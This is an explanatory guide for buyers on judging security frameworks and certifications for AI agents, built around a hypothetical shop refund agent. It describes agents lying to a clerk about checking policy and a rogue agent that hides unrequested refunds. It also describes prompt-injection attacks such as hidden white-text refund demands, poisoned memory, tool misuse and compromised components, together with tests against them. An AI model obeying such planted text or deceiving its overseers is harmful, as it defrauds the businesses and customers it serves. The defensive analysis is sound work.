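# How buyers can judge competing security frameworks for AI agents

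## What the frameworks are and three tests for judging them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or payments. Businesses use agents to answer customers, handle purchasing and maintain computers, and the firms that sell them often cite a framework to support their security claims. A framework here means any published document that organises the risks of agents, the safeguards against those risks (called "controls") or the tests for them. Government agencies, standards bodies, non-profit groups and vendors all publish frameworks. A document can be called a framework even if nobody has checked its contents, so buyers learn little from being told that an agent "follows" one.

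### Why tools change the security problem

An AI agent acts on its own output, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the language model as one part of a system that also includes external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning process. Each of these additions gives an attacker another way in. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

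For example, an AI support agent at an online shop reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and may issue refunds of up to $200. It needs access to the order database and to an inbox that anyone can email, and it needs permission to instruct the payment service.

That last fact matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as instructions. Security researchers call it "hijacking" when the planted text changes what the agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. The developer combines the company's instructions and the outside text into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Nothing inside the model marks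 which parts of the prompt are instructions.

David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so the database never executes the rest. Language models have no equivalent, and he thinks there may never be one.

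Suppose a customer writes to the shop about a late parcel and adds a line, in white text on a white background, saying that the finance team has approved a $200 refund on this order and every earlier one, so please pay now. The model may well ignore the line, but it may also pay. The possible loss depends on what the agent's tools can do, and David C tells designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the refund agent, that means $200 for each order the attacker can name (fifty refunds make $10,000), plus whatever the order lookup reveals about other customers.

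The $200 limit is safer in the payment service's code than in the prompt, where an attacker's text may override it. If the code rejects larger amounts, no wording will get a $500 refund through, although an attacker could still get fifty refunds of $199 unless the code counts those too. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards like this. He also passes on a stricter rule, from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Customers cannot issue refunds, so the refund agent could not issue one while reading a customer's email. A clerk or a separate program would have to approve it, which makes the product safer but less convenient.

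Besides planting text, an attacker can compromise a component that the agent uses. A hypothetical scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners resembles the refund agent. A company runs an agent that sorts support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A buyer who asked only about the language model would have missed every step of this attack.

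### Five kinds of document

The documents that vendors cite serve different purposes. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, publishes lists of risks, including one for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes catalogues of controls. It also publishes profiles, which apply a general framework to one setting by ranking and annotating the framework's outcomes. Other documents teach a method of threat modelling, which means working out how someone could attack a particular system. There are also certification schemes for agents, such as AIUC-1, and many vendors have written their own frameworks.

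| Kind of document | What it contains | What a buyer can ask the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Named ways in which agents fail or attackers abuse them | Which of these risks apply to this agent, and what have you done about each? |
| Control catalogue or profile | Safeguards or desired outcomes, sometimes ranked for one setting | Which items are in place, which did you leave out, and why? |
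| Threat-modelling method | Steps for working out how an attacker could harm a system | May we see the threat model for this agent, with its date and open problems? |
| Certification scheme | Requirements, ways of checking them, and rules for issuing certificates | Which product and version did the certifier check, and when does the certificate lapse? |
| Vendor framework | The seller's own arrangement of risks and controls | Who outside your company has checked it, and what does it leave out? |

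*Conformity assessment* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), offers a useful way to read all five. It is a guide for people who draft standards, but it also lists purchasers among its intended users. It separates requirements for the product, methods for checking them, and rules for running a scheme. For the refund agent, "a person must approve any refund above $200" is a requirement. "Send a hundred requests for $201 and count the payments" is a method. "Repeat the test after every change of model, and withdraw the certificate if any payment goes through" is a rule for a scheme. A risk list can be excellent without containing any of these, but a vendor cannot "pass" such a list.

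### A sound framework and a product that meets it

Whether a framework is sound and whether a product meets it are separate questions, but sales material tends to merge them. Orchid Security's *AI Agent Security Frameworks* (2026) is a fairly typical example. The company, which sells identity-management software, compares guidance from several well-known bodies and then explains how its own product "maps to" the parts about identity and access. Even if the comparison is entirely fair, it is evidence about the guidance, not about the product. "Maps to" means only that the product and the guidance deal with the same subjects. The company does not name any requirement that the product has passed or anyone who tested it.

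A claim to be "aligned with" a framework can mean even less, however good the framework is. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its widely used Cybersecurity Framework, the framework describes a set of outcomes and lets each organisation decide how to reach them and how to measure success. NIST does not certify or endorse products under the framework and has no plans to. An organisation may write a "current profile" of the outcomes it achieves and a "target profile" of those it would like to achieve. A vendor with only a target profile could truthfully say that it uses the framework. This flexibility is deliberate and probably helps companies plan their own security, but it leaves outsiders very little to check.

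Other fields had this problem earlier. ISO 26000, the international guidance on social responsibility, contains no requirements that an auditor could check an organisation against. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) therefore states that certification to it does not exist. A company can still claim to be aligned with ISO 26000, and no auditor can contradict it.

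OWASP acknowledges the same difficulty in its 2021 list of risks for web applications, an earlier counterpart to its list for agents. It calls the web list primarily an awareness document and warns that the risks it describes are not necessarily easy to test for. Most forms of testing cannot assess one entry, "Insecure Design". OWASP discourages vendors from claiming full coverage of the list "because it's simply untrue", and directs anyone who wants a standard to its Application Security Verification Standard, which it designed for testing. OWASP does not certify products or services, so a vendor that advertises an "OWASP certification" is mistaken.

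A well-known name can still indicate a real check. NIST runs validation programmes for some kinds of security product, in which accredited independent laboratories test products and NIST validates those that conform. "Validated by NIST" under such a programme means that the product passed independent testing. Buyers can easily confuse this with "aligned with NIST", which may mean nothing.

Buyers can make the vendor restate a vague claim until it is specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a buyer can't test the claim "Our refund agent is aligned with leading guidance on excessive permissions." A testable version would be "The payment service rejects any refund above $200, and any second refund on the same order, whatever the agent sends," which a buyer could check in a morning.

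### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the standard terms for classifying checks by the checker's relation to the product. In a first-party check, the organisation that provides the product checks it. In a second-party check, the checker has a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a body that represents purchasers. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

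An attack on the refund agent is first-party work if the vendor's engineers do it, second-party if the shop does it before signing the contract, and third-party if a laboratory with no tie to either does it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an outside consultant, however well known, is still doing a first-party check if it acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Payment alone does not make a check first-party, since vendors commonly pay certifiers too. A buyer should ask who chose the tests, who could stop the work and who decided what to publish.

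The same vocabulary has separate terms for the statements that result from a check. A declaration is a vendor's own statement that its product meets the requirements. Certification is a third party's statement that a product or an organisation meets them. Accreditation is a higher body's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, so calling an agent "accredited" would misuse the term. Each statement has a scope, which is the range of things it covers, and ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

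ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so "certified by ISO" is always wrong. Other bodies certify organizations to ISO standards. Certifiers don't have to be accredited, and ISO says that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. Buyers can look up certificates from accredited certifiers in a public database, IAF CertSearch. They should also find out who accredited the certifier. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company that wrote AIUC-1 also accredits the framework's auditors.

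### The three tests

Three tests follow from this: whether anyone can check a requirement, whether someone independent has checked it, and how precisely the author states what the claim leaves out. Each test has levels from 0 to 3. The levels are specific to this reference, not an official scale, and are meant to help buyers compare different kinds of documents.

**Testability** is how far anyone can check a requirement.

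| Level | Meaning | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody could check it | "The agent handles refunds responsibly." |
| 1 | An assessor can form an opinion from documents or interviews | "The vendor regularly reviews the agent's refund permissions." |
| 2 | An assessor can test it, but has to choose the method or the pass mark | "The agent resists prompt injection in customers' emails." |
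| 3 | The requirement comes with a repeatable test and a pass mark | "Send the agent each of the 200 listed emails five times. It passes if the payment service pays nothing above $200 and nothing on an order already refunded." |

The last row calls for five repetitions because a single clean run proves little. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. Even within their guidance, some instructions are much easier to test than others. An assessor must decide what counts as robust in "Implement robust input validation", whereas a technician can directly test a rule that agents must have no write access to logs.

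**Independent validation** is how far someone without a stake in the result has checked the claim. (ISO/IEC gives the word "validation" a narrower technical meaning; here it has its everyday one.)

| Level | Meaning | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The author's word only, including the word of consultants under its control | The vendor reports that its own team attacked the agent and obtained no refunds. |
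| 1 | An independent party has reviewed documents but tested nothing | An auditor confirms that a written procedure for approving refunds exists. |
| 2 | An independent party has run tests that outsiders cannot repeat | A laboratory attacks the agent for two weeks and gives buyers a summary of the results. |
| 3 | Outside testing that others can reproduce | The laboratory also releases the emails, the agent's version and settings, and the scoring rule, so that a second team can rerun the test. |

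This scale is for judging evidence supplied by the vendor or the framework's author, so it leaves out a buyer's own trial, even though that may well be the best evidence the buyer ever gets.

**Stated limits** are how precisely a framework or certificate sets out what it does not cover.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | "Secure refunds, guaranteed." |
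| 1 | A general warning | "No AI system is free of risk." |
| 2 | Scope and version, but no expiry date or known failures | "Covers version 4.2 reading emails in English. Excludes attachments." |
| 3 | Scope, version, expiry and known failures | The same, plus: "Lapses on 30 June or at the next change of model. In testing, 3 of 1,000 planted emails obtained a refund." |

This scale is designed to rank the vendor that admits to three failures in a thousand above the one that guarantees security. If prompt injection has no complete cure, a record with no failures more likely reflects weak testing or selective reporting than a perfect agent. David C likewise advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to "stop" the attack.

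All three tests apply to frameworks as well as products, but they check slightly different things. Independent validation of a product means an outsider has confirmed that the refund agent meets a requirement, while independent validation of a framework means an outsider has shown that meeting the requirement makes successful attacks rarer. A framework could reach level 3 on testability, with a clear pass mark for every item, and stay at 0 on validation because nobody has studied whether the items help.

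For that reason, a buyer should not add the scores together. The claim "Every refund in the log carries a date" is testable, an auditor could confirm it in minutes, and the vendor could state its limits exactly, but it would not prevent any fraudulent refunds.

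## Expert consensus: the OWASP guidance for agents

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists ten security risks that agents face and gives advice on reducing each one. Its evidence is expert consensus, meaning that people who know the field agreed these risks matter most and supported their choice with examples of real attacks. OWASP has other documents for agents that are easier to test against, but vendors can cite any of them under the well-known OWASP name.

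### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, who worked on the list for over a year. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, mention hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The organisations consulted, listed in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), are a good mix. They include NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus, JPMorgan and the pest-control company Rentokil, as well as firms that sell security products, such as Microsoft and Tenable.

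OWASP's page for the list calls it "globally peer-reviewed". Here that means OWASP published a draft for comment and asked an Expert Review Board for its views. At an academic journal, an editor would send the work to outside experts and could reject it on their advice. The board had eleven members, six of whom worked for Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Zenity, which sells security for agents. The others included one researcher from NIST and two from the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP also announced that the European Commission was represented, but the leaders' list of members includes no Commission employee, only someone who advises the EU.

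Some of the review took place in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss their work. *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, an early draft of the entry on tool misuse by Gaurav M and Goodman, gave the example of an email summariser that also has permission to delete messages. A reviewer asked whether this was "a classic permissions problem" and not specific to agents. The reply was that it absolutely was a permissions problem, but also one of the biggest in tool use. Reviewers thought several other examples belonged under different entries, and Gaurav M and Goodman agreed to drop some and defended others. Few vendors expose their frameworks to real criticism like this, but it was almost entirely about where one risk ends and the next begins. Nobody in the exchange asked how often such misuse happens or whether the suggested safeguards prevent it. The review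 is level 1 on the scale for independent validation, because outsiders reviewed the text but tested nothing.

The order of the ten risks is harder to assess. Sotiropoulos describes the list as a combination of real incidents and expert views, but neither he nor OWASP's announcement explains how the group chose these ten or why one ranks above another. A second OWASP project, which produces a severity score called AIVSS, has its own list of ten risks for agents "in descending order of expert-assessed severity". It ranks the manipulation of an agent's goals last, while the Top 10 ranks it first. The lists differ even though Zenity's Michael Bargury sat on the Top 10's review board and co-leads the scoring project. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each group defines its categories, since the scoring project's example of tool misuse begins with injected instructions, which the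 Top 10 might well classify as goal hijacking. Whatever the cause, a low position on the list is not a good reason for a buyer to worry less about a risk.

Companies that sell agent security helped write the list, reviewed it and supplied many of the endorsements in OWASP's announcement, one of which promotes the endorser's own product by name. Such companies also sponsor the wider project, including F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, which joined in September 2026. These firms see attacks that outsiders don't, so the list would probably be worse without them, but they also gain if buyers come to think of agent security as a new field that needs new products. Their interest doesn't seem to have badly distorted the text, since OWASP's first recommendation against tool misuse is to give the agent fewer permissions, which doesn't require buying anything.

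### The ten risks and the value of shared names

Several versions of the names are in use, partly because OWASP's own material still contains some from earlier drafts. For example, its launch announcement uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and some of Sotiropoulos's slides use "Memory & Context Injection". The table uses the final names, with examples from the online shop's refund agent.

| Code | OWASP's name | What it could mean for the refund agent |
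|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email turns "answer this customer" into "pay this customer" |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses its legitimate refund tool to make fifty payments that nobody is owed |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent picks up a manager's stored login and approves its own refunds |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker takes over the add-on that looks up orders |
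| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a script that an attacker described in an attachment |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | A false note in the agent's memory, "always refund this customer", affects its decisions for weeks |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges a message from the warehouse agent saying that the goods came back |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One mistaken fraud alert leads other agents to freeze hundreds of accounts |
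| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The agent assures a clerk that it has checked the policy, and the clerk approves a fraudulent refund |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its task, pays refunds that nobody requested and hides them |

A list like this is useful even if its ranking is wrong or its safeguards don't work, because it gives buyers and vendors shared names for the risks. One vendor's "prompt security" may be another's "runtime integrity", and without shared names a buyer can't tell whether the two companies have dealt with the same problem. A buyer who has the list can send every vendor the same ten questions and compare the answers. Some of those questions will be ones the buyer would otherwise have missed, since someone who has read only about prompt injection is unlikely to ask what the agent remembers from last month, or whose login it uses.

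Good names also help people find the right remedy. In the GitHub discussion, the authors considered cases where one agent gets another to do something harmful. They reasoned that if the first agent pretends to be someone else, the problem is identity. If it persuades the second agent to do something it was already allowed to do, the problem is tool misuse. A company that confused the two might buy an excellent identity system and remain just as exposed to persuasion.

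Shared categories also let people pool what they learn. Nobody can count how often tool misuse occurs until organisations define it the same way. Other bodies have started to adopt OWASP's terms. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* brings entries from the list into an AI governance framework for the financial industry, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and NVIDIA have drawn on OWASP's earlier work on threats to agents. Consensus is also faster than experiment. A careful experiment on each of the ten risks would have taken years, and businesses were already deploying agents. An agreed set of questions is very useful to a buyer who has to choose an agent this quarter, even though the list doesn't contain the answers.

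### Turning tool misuse into a test

Tool misuse, in OWASP's sense, is what happens when an agent has legitimate access to a tool and uses it unsafely, whether because an attacker tricked it or because its instructions were ambiguous. If the tool itself is malicious, the problem belongs under the supply-chain entry. The developer Velida, in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's eight safeguards and tries to apply them to an agent he built to answer questions about his own health data. In short, they are:

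1. Give each tool only the access it needs, with a maximum rate of use and a list of permitted destinations.
2. Authenticate every use of a tool, and require a person's confirmation for high-impact actions.
3. Run tools in isolation and block unapproved network connections.
4. Check each proposed action against a policy before it runs.
5. Set ceilings on cost or use, and cut the agent off when it exceeds them.
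6. Issue temporary credentials that expire after use.
7. Fix the exact name and version of each tool, and refuse to act if there is any doubt about which one the agent means.
8. Keep logs that nobody can alter, and watch them for unusual patterns.

This advice is sensible, and most of it is ordinary software controls. However, Velida had to make many decisions that OWASP leaves open. OWASP asks for limits, for example, but he chose to refuse requests for more than 365 days of data and to return at most 50 records at a time. He concluded that his agent met five of the eight safeguards fully and three partly, but he had to decide what "fully" meant. For the third safeguard, he judged a true sandbox unnecessary and instead fixed the one address that his tools can contact. That seems reasonable for a hobby project that can only read data, but a stricter assessor might have called it partial.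 Most of these safeguards are at level 2 on the testability scale.

The shop has to make the same kind of decisions before it can use the entry to accept or reject a refund agent.

| What the test needs | What OWASP's safeguards specify | What the shop might decide |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on single refunds | A person confirms "high-impact" actions | A clerk approves anything above $200 |
| A limit on the total | Each tool has a maximum rate | One refund per order and $1,000 a day |
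| A source of attacks | Nothing | 200 different emails, half of them written by an outside tester who knows how the agent works |
| A number of attempts | Nothing | Each email five times |
| A pass mark | Nothing | The payment service's log shows no refund on any test order |
| A fixed product | Nothing about the version under test | The same model, prompt and tools that the shop will use |

The test has two parts. In the first, a technician bypasses the language model and asks the payment service directly for a $201 refund, a second refund on the same order, and enough small refunds to pass $1,000 in a day. A few attempts are enough because ordinary code normally gives the same answer each time. In the second, the technician sends the agent the 200 emails, all about test orders that do not qualify for a refund. Any payment, even $5, is a failure. This part is necessary because the limits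 in the code do not stop a fraudulent refund of $199.

A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something fails to happen in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. If none of the 200 emails obtains a refund, the shop can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar emails would. An attacker who sends 200 new ones could still get up to three refunds on average, worth at most $600. Repeating the emails helps to catch those that work only occasionally, but 1,000 runs of 200 emails are not 1,000 independent trials, so the vendor should not advertise a rate below 0.3%. The calculation also covers only emails like the ones in the test, not better ones written by an attacker who studies each failure.

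### Requirements and runtime rules

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists 191 requirements in twelve chapters, one of which is about agents. OWASP intends every requirement to be verifiable and recommends citing specific ones when buying AI systems. It has locked the text of version 1.0, the current stable edition, and is preparing version 1.01.

Each requirement belongs to one of three assurance levels, which are separate from the 0-to-3 scales used here. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. A refund agent that handles customers' personal data would need Level 2.

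The requirements are worded more precisely than the advice in the Top 10. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, for example, reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can compare the schedule with the dates on which the company replaced the credentials, but a company that schedules a replacement every ten years and keeps to it would still satisfy the wording. The standard's wiki suggests audit steps for each requirement and lists open problems, which should make it harder for two auditors to reach different answers. The wording remains at level 2 for testability until the buyer adds a number, such as "every 30 days".

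OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework, does not explain how to assess risk and does not endorse products. Like other catalogues of requirements, it helps an assessor confirm that a safeguard is present, but not that it stops attackers.

The Agent Control Standard applies later, once the agent is running. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines "hooks", which are points where an agent platform lets other software step in, and how safety policies can use them. For the refund agent, a hook might sit just before each payment. The agent proposes a refund, a separate program checks it against the shop's rules, and the payment goes ahead only if the rules allow it. This is much the same as the fourth safeguard against tool misuse, which Velida had not formally built. A common standard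 would let the shop keep its rules when it moves to another vendor's platform.

That is a practical advantage, and buyers can test it by writing a rule and trying to break it. But a vendor that supports the standard only provides a place for rules. If the shop sets the limit at $20,000 by mistake, the software will enforce that limit.

### A severity score and its arithmetic

AIVSS, the OWASP severity score mentioned earlier, gives a number from 0 to 10 to a weakness in an agent. It is at version 0.8, so it has not yet had a full first release. The calculation begins with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate flaws in ordinary software, and then adds something for the features that make agents more dangerous:

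*Uplift* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *Uplift*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and memory, each of which the assessor marks as 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack can work, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M*, for mitigation, is 1 if the safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong.

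In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker plants instructions in a public-facing agent that can generate code inside the company. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the ten factors add up to 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52. With no mitigation, the final score is 9.9, which counts as "critical".

Most of the judgement goes into choosing *M*. If the assessor decides that the safeguards in this example are strong, the score falls from 9.9 to 6.6, which is "medium". No weakness with "strong" safeguards can score above 6.7, however catastrophic it would be. OWASP defines strong safeguards as effective, validated and consistently enforceable, and tells assessors to assume the worst unless someone can demonstrate otherwise. It also says that the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards is provisional. The designers agreed on it themselves and plan to adjust it once organisations report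 real results. A buyer who sees a reassuring score should therefore ask for *M* first, and then for the test results that justify it.

The uplift makes it harder to separate the worst problems from the rest, because seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are critical under AIVSS, compared with three under CVSS. It can also turn a small flaw into a large one. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant towards inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP explains that the danger in such cases comes mostly from how the company has set up the agent, and usefully advises restricting the agent rather than fixing the flaw. The assistant in this example had no tools that mattered to the attack. The same manipulation would score far higher if the assistant had access to a bank account, which suggests that goal manipulation ranks low on the AIVSS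 list partly because of the example OWASP chose.

OWASP tells users to treat scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never to average scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 does not represent the same amount of harm as the gap between 9 and 10. This is sound advice, but it raises a question about the scoring formula, which adds and multiplies such numbers. The score can help a company decide what to fix first, but it is poor evidence for comparing two vendors, particularly if each vendor did its own scoring.

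### What incident data adds to expert opinion

OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software built on large language models in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Contrast Security, wrote the first draft alone over a weekend in the spring of 2023. The 2026 edition involved hundreds of experts, and OWASP says it also used research from thousands of real incidents. Wilson describes this as testing the community's expertise against what has happened, and Bargury says this is the first edition to weigh the experts' ranking against a large body of incident data.

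According to Bargury, the clearest agreement between the two was on "Excessive Agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it should have. It ranked sixth in the 2025 edition and is now third. Bargury's company sells protection against this problem, so he has an interest in the result, but a ranking backed by outside data is still better than his opinion alone.

Incident reports can correct some expert mistakes. Specialists tend to spend their time on new and clever attacks, and may overrate them because they find them interesting. If thousands of reports show that most losses come from routine mistakes with permissions, those mistakes should move up the list. So should a risk that experts had dismissed, if it keeps turning up.

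Other errors will remain. Companies don't report every incident, and many never notice one, so attacks that leave obvious damage will be overrepresented. Estimating how likely an attack is also requires knowing how many agents are running, and few people do. The data will contain little about types of attack that appeared last month and nothing about disasters that haven't happened yet. Sorting incidents into categories still requires expert judgement. OWASP's announcement does not explain how the project weighted the two sources when they disagreed.

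Even perfect data of this kind would show only which risks are common. To learn which safeguards work, researchers would have to compare similar agents with and without a safeguard. The exercise also applied to the LLM list, not the agentic one, which uses incidents as illustrations. A vendor that describes the agentic Top 10 as "validated against thousands of incidents" has confused the two lists.

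### What "OWASP compliant" can mean

OWASP calls its agentic list "a clear starting point" for reducing risk. The AISVS project classes the list as awareness material, much as OWASP does with its list for web applications. The licence on OWASP's guide to agentic threats lets people reuse the material, but not in a way that suggests OWASP endorses them.

When the leaders of the Top 10 launched the list, they also announced an Adoption Challenge, which offers organisations "recognition, certification, and dedicated RSAC showcases" (RSAC is a large security conference) for putting the list into practice. They did not say in their post what the certificate would confirm or who would check it. Offering certification also seems inconsistent with OWASP's general position that it does not certify products or services. A certificate from the challenge might reflect serious work, but a buyer should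 treat it as recognition for taking part unless the vendor can produce the requirements, the test results and the name of an independent assessor.

Other companies have filled the gap with their own tests and claims. LatticeFlow AI has turned the ten risks into 41 controls, with evaluations that an agent can pass or fail. This may improve on the original, but LatticeFlow set the pass marks, so an agent that meets them has passed its tests, not OWASP's. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* claims "mitigation coverage across all 10" risks. "Coverage" could mean that its products prevent nearly every attack in each category or that they have some feature related to each one. The company contributed to the list, which is good evidence that it understands the risks but doesn't show how well its products deal with them.

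"OWASP compliant" has no fixed meaning, so buyers should first ask which document the vendor means. If it is the agentic Top 10, the phrase can mean at most that the company has considered ten risks and done something about those that apply. If the vendor instead says that an outside laboratory checked version 4.2 of its agent against every Level 2 requirement in AISVS 1.0, and provides a list of the requirements the agent failed, the claim is specific enough that someone could prove it wrong.

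## Public drafting: NIST profiles and other government guidance

Like OWASP, NIST relies heavily on expert opinion, but it drafts its documents in public, lets anyone comment and explains many of the changes it plans to make. The process is slow, and by 5 December 2026 none of NIST's four main projects on agent security had produced a final text. A vendor that claims to follow one of them is therefore following, at most, a draft or a blog post.

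According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents NIST had already published keep the old wording. A vendor that advertises an "SI agent" is probably using NIST's new term, not claiming that its product is smarter than humans.

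### How NIST drafts a document

The Cyber AI Profile is a good example of the process. It takes the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and adds notes on what AI changes about each one. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, describe the early steps, and NIST's later papers supply the rest:

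1. In February 2025, NIST published a concept paper and asked for views on it.
2. It held a public workshop in April and three public working sessions in August and September.
3. It published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.
4. It received more than 1,400 comments, and held three more sessions in April and May 2026 to discuss how to respond.
5. It still has to publish an initial public draft, take comments on that and issue a final text. Its roadmap leaves room for a second public draft.

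The comments have already led NIST to reconsider a central feature of the preliminary draft, which gives every outcome a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational"). NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session reports that commenters found these levels unclear and asked how NIST had assigned them. NIST now prefers to drop priorities, partly because a hospital and a shop need different ones and partly because any ranking could soon be out of date. A vendor that advertises "all high-priority outcomes met" is relying on a ranking that NIST may abandon.

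Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where AI seems to change nothing. Companies may disagree about what is standard. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for agents' privileges, for example, and for the tests an agent must pass before it returns to service after an incident. That would have made the Profile much easier to test against, but the options NIST proposed only reword the phrase or its definition.

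Commenters also disagreed with each other about AI bills of materials, which list the models, data sets and other components in a product. Several wanted the Profile to include them because auditors could use them to trace where each component came from. Others thought the standards and tools for them were too immature. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on usability favours a short standard set of contents, but concedes that writing one might distract from the Profile's purpose.

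Public comment is good at finding text that is confusing, incomplete or in conflict with other rules, but much worse at showing whether the advice works. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how they would use the draft, whether its topics were sufficient, how it compared with their current practices and which other documents it should cite. They did not ask for test results. Some companies may have included results among the 1,400 comments, but collecting comments does not test the advice, and the Profile is at level 1 for independent validation, like the OWASP list. NIST's standards centre, now called CAISI, runs experiments on agent hijacking, but they test agents rather than the Profile.

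The draft does better on stated limits. It reaches level 2 because it has a date, a defined scope and a clear warning that the text is still in development.

### Where each project stands

The table gives the latest status that NIST had published by 5 December 2026.

| Project | Latest step | Status | What a vendor could be following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), now the "Cyber SI Profile" | Preliminary draft, 16 December 2025; last working session, 12 May 2026 | NIST is reviewing comments | The preliminary draft |
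| Control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems (COSAiS, renamed COSIS on 20 October 2026) | Concept paper, 14 August 2025 | Both overlays are still proposals | No text specific to agents |
| Agent identity | Blog posts, 27 August and 27 October 2026 | Early work | Ideas in a blog post |
| Attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | Initial public draft, 9 November 2026 | Open for comment until 18 December 2026 | Draft definitions |

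The source for the Profile's status is NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, reported that NIST planned to publish the initial public draft in 2026. Less than four weeks of that year remain.

The overlays matter more to a buyer, because they will be closer to a list of requirements. An overlay is a tailored selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of safeguards. The only outline NIST has published is for predictive AI, such as a model that estimates whether an order is fraudulent. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from May, the volume on agents will be IR 8605D, and the series should appear between 2026 and early 2027. Because the agent overlay has not been published yet, a vendor that claims its agent "meets the NIST agent overlay" is mistaken.

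The identity project deals with how computer systems recognise an agent and decide what it may do. Many companies let agents use an employee's login, and NIST warns that this makes it impossible to prove later who did what. If the refund agent uses a clerk's account, for example, the shop can't show whether the clerk or the agent paid a fraudulent claim. NIST wants systems to tell agents from people, link each agent to the person it acts for, and record its actions under its own identity. Two blog posts on the subject are useful to engineers, though neither is a standard. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) makes the general case for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers principles for designing such systems.

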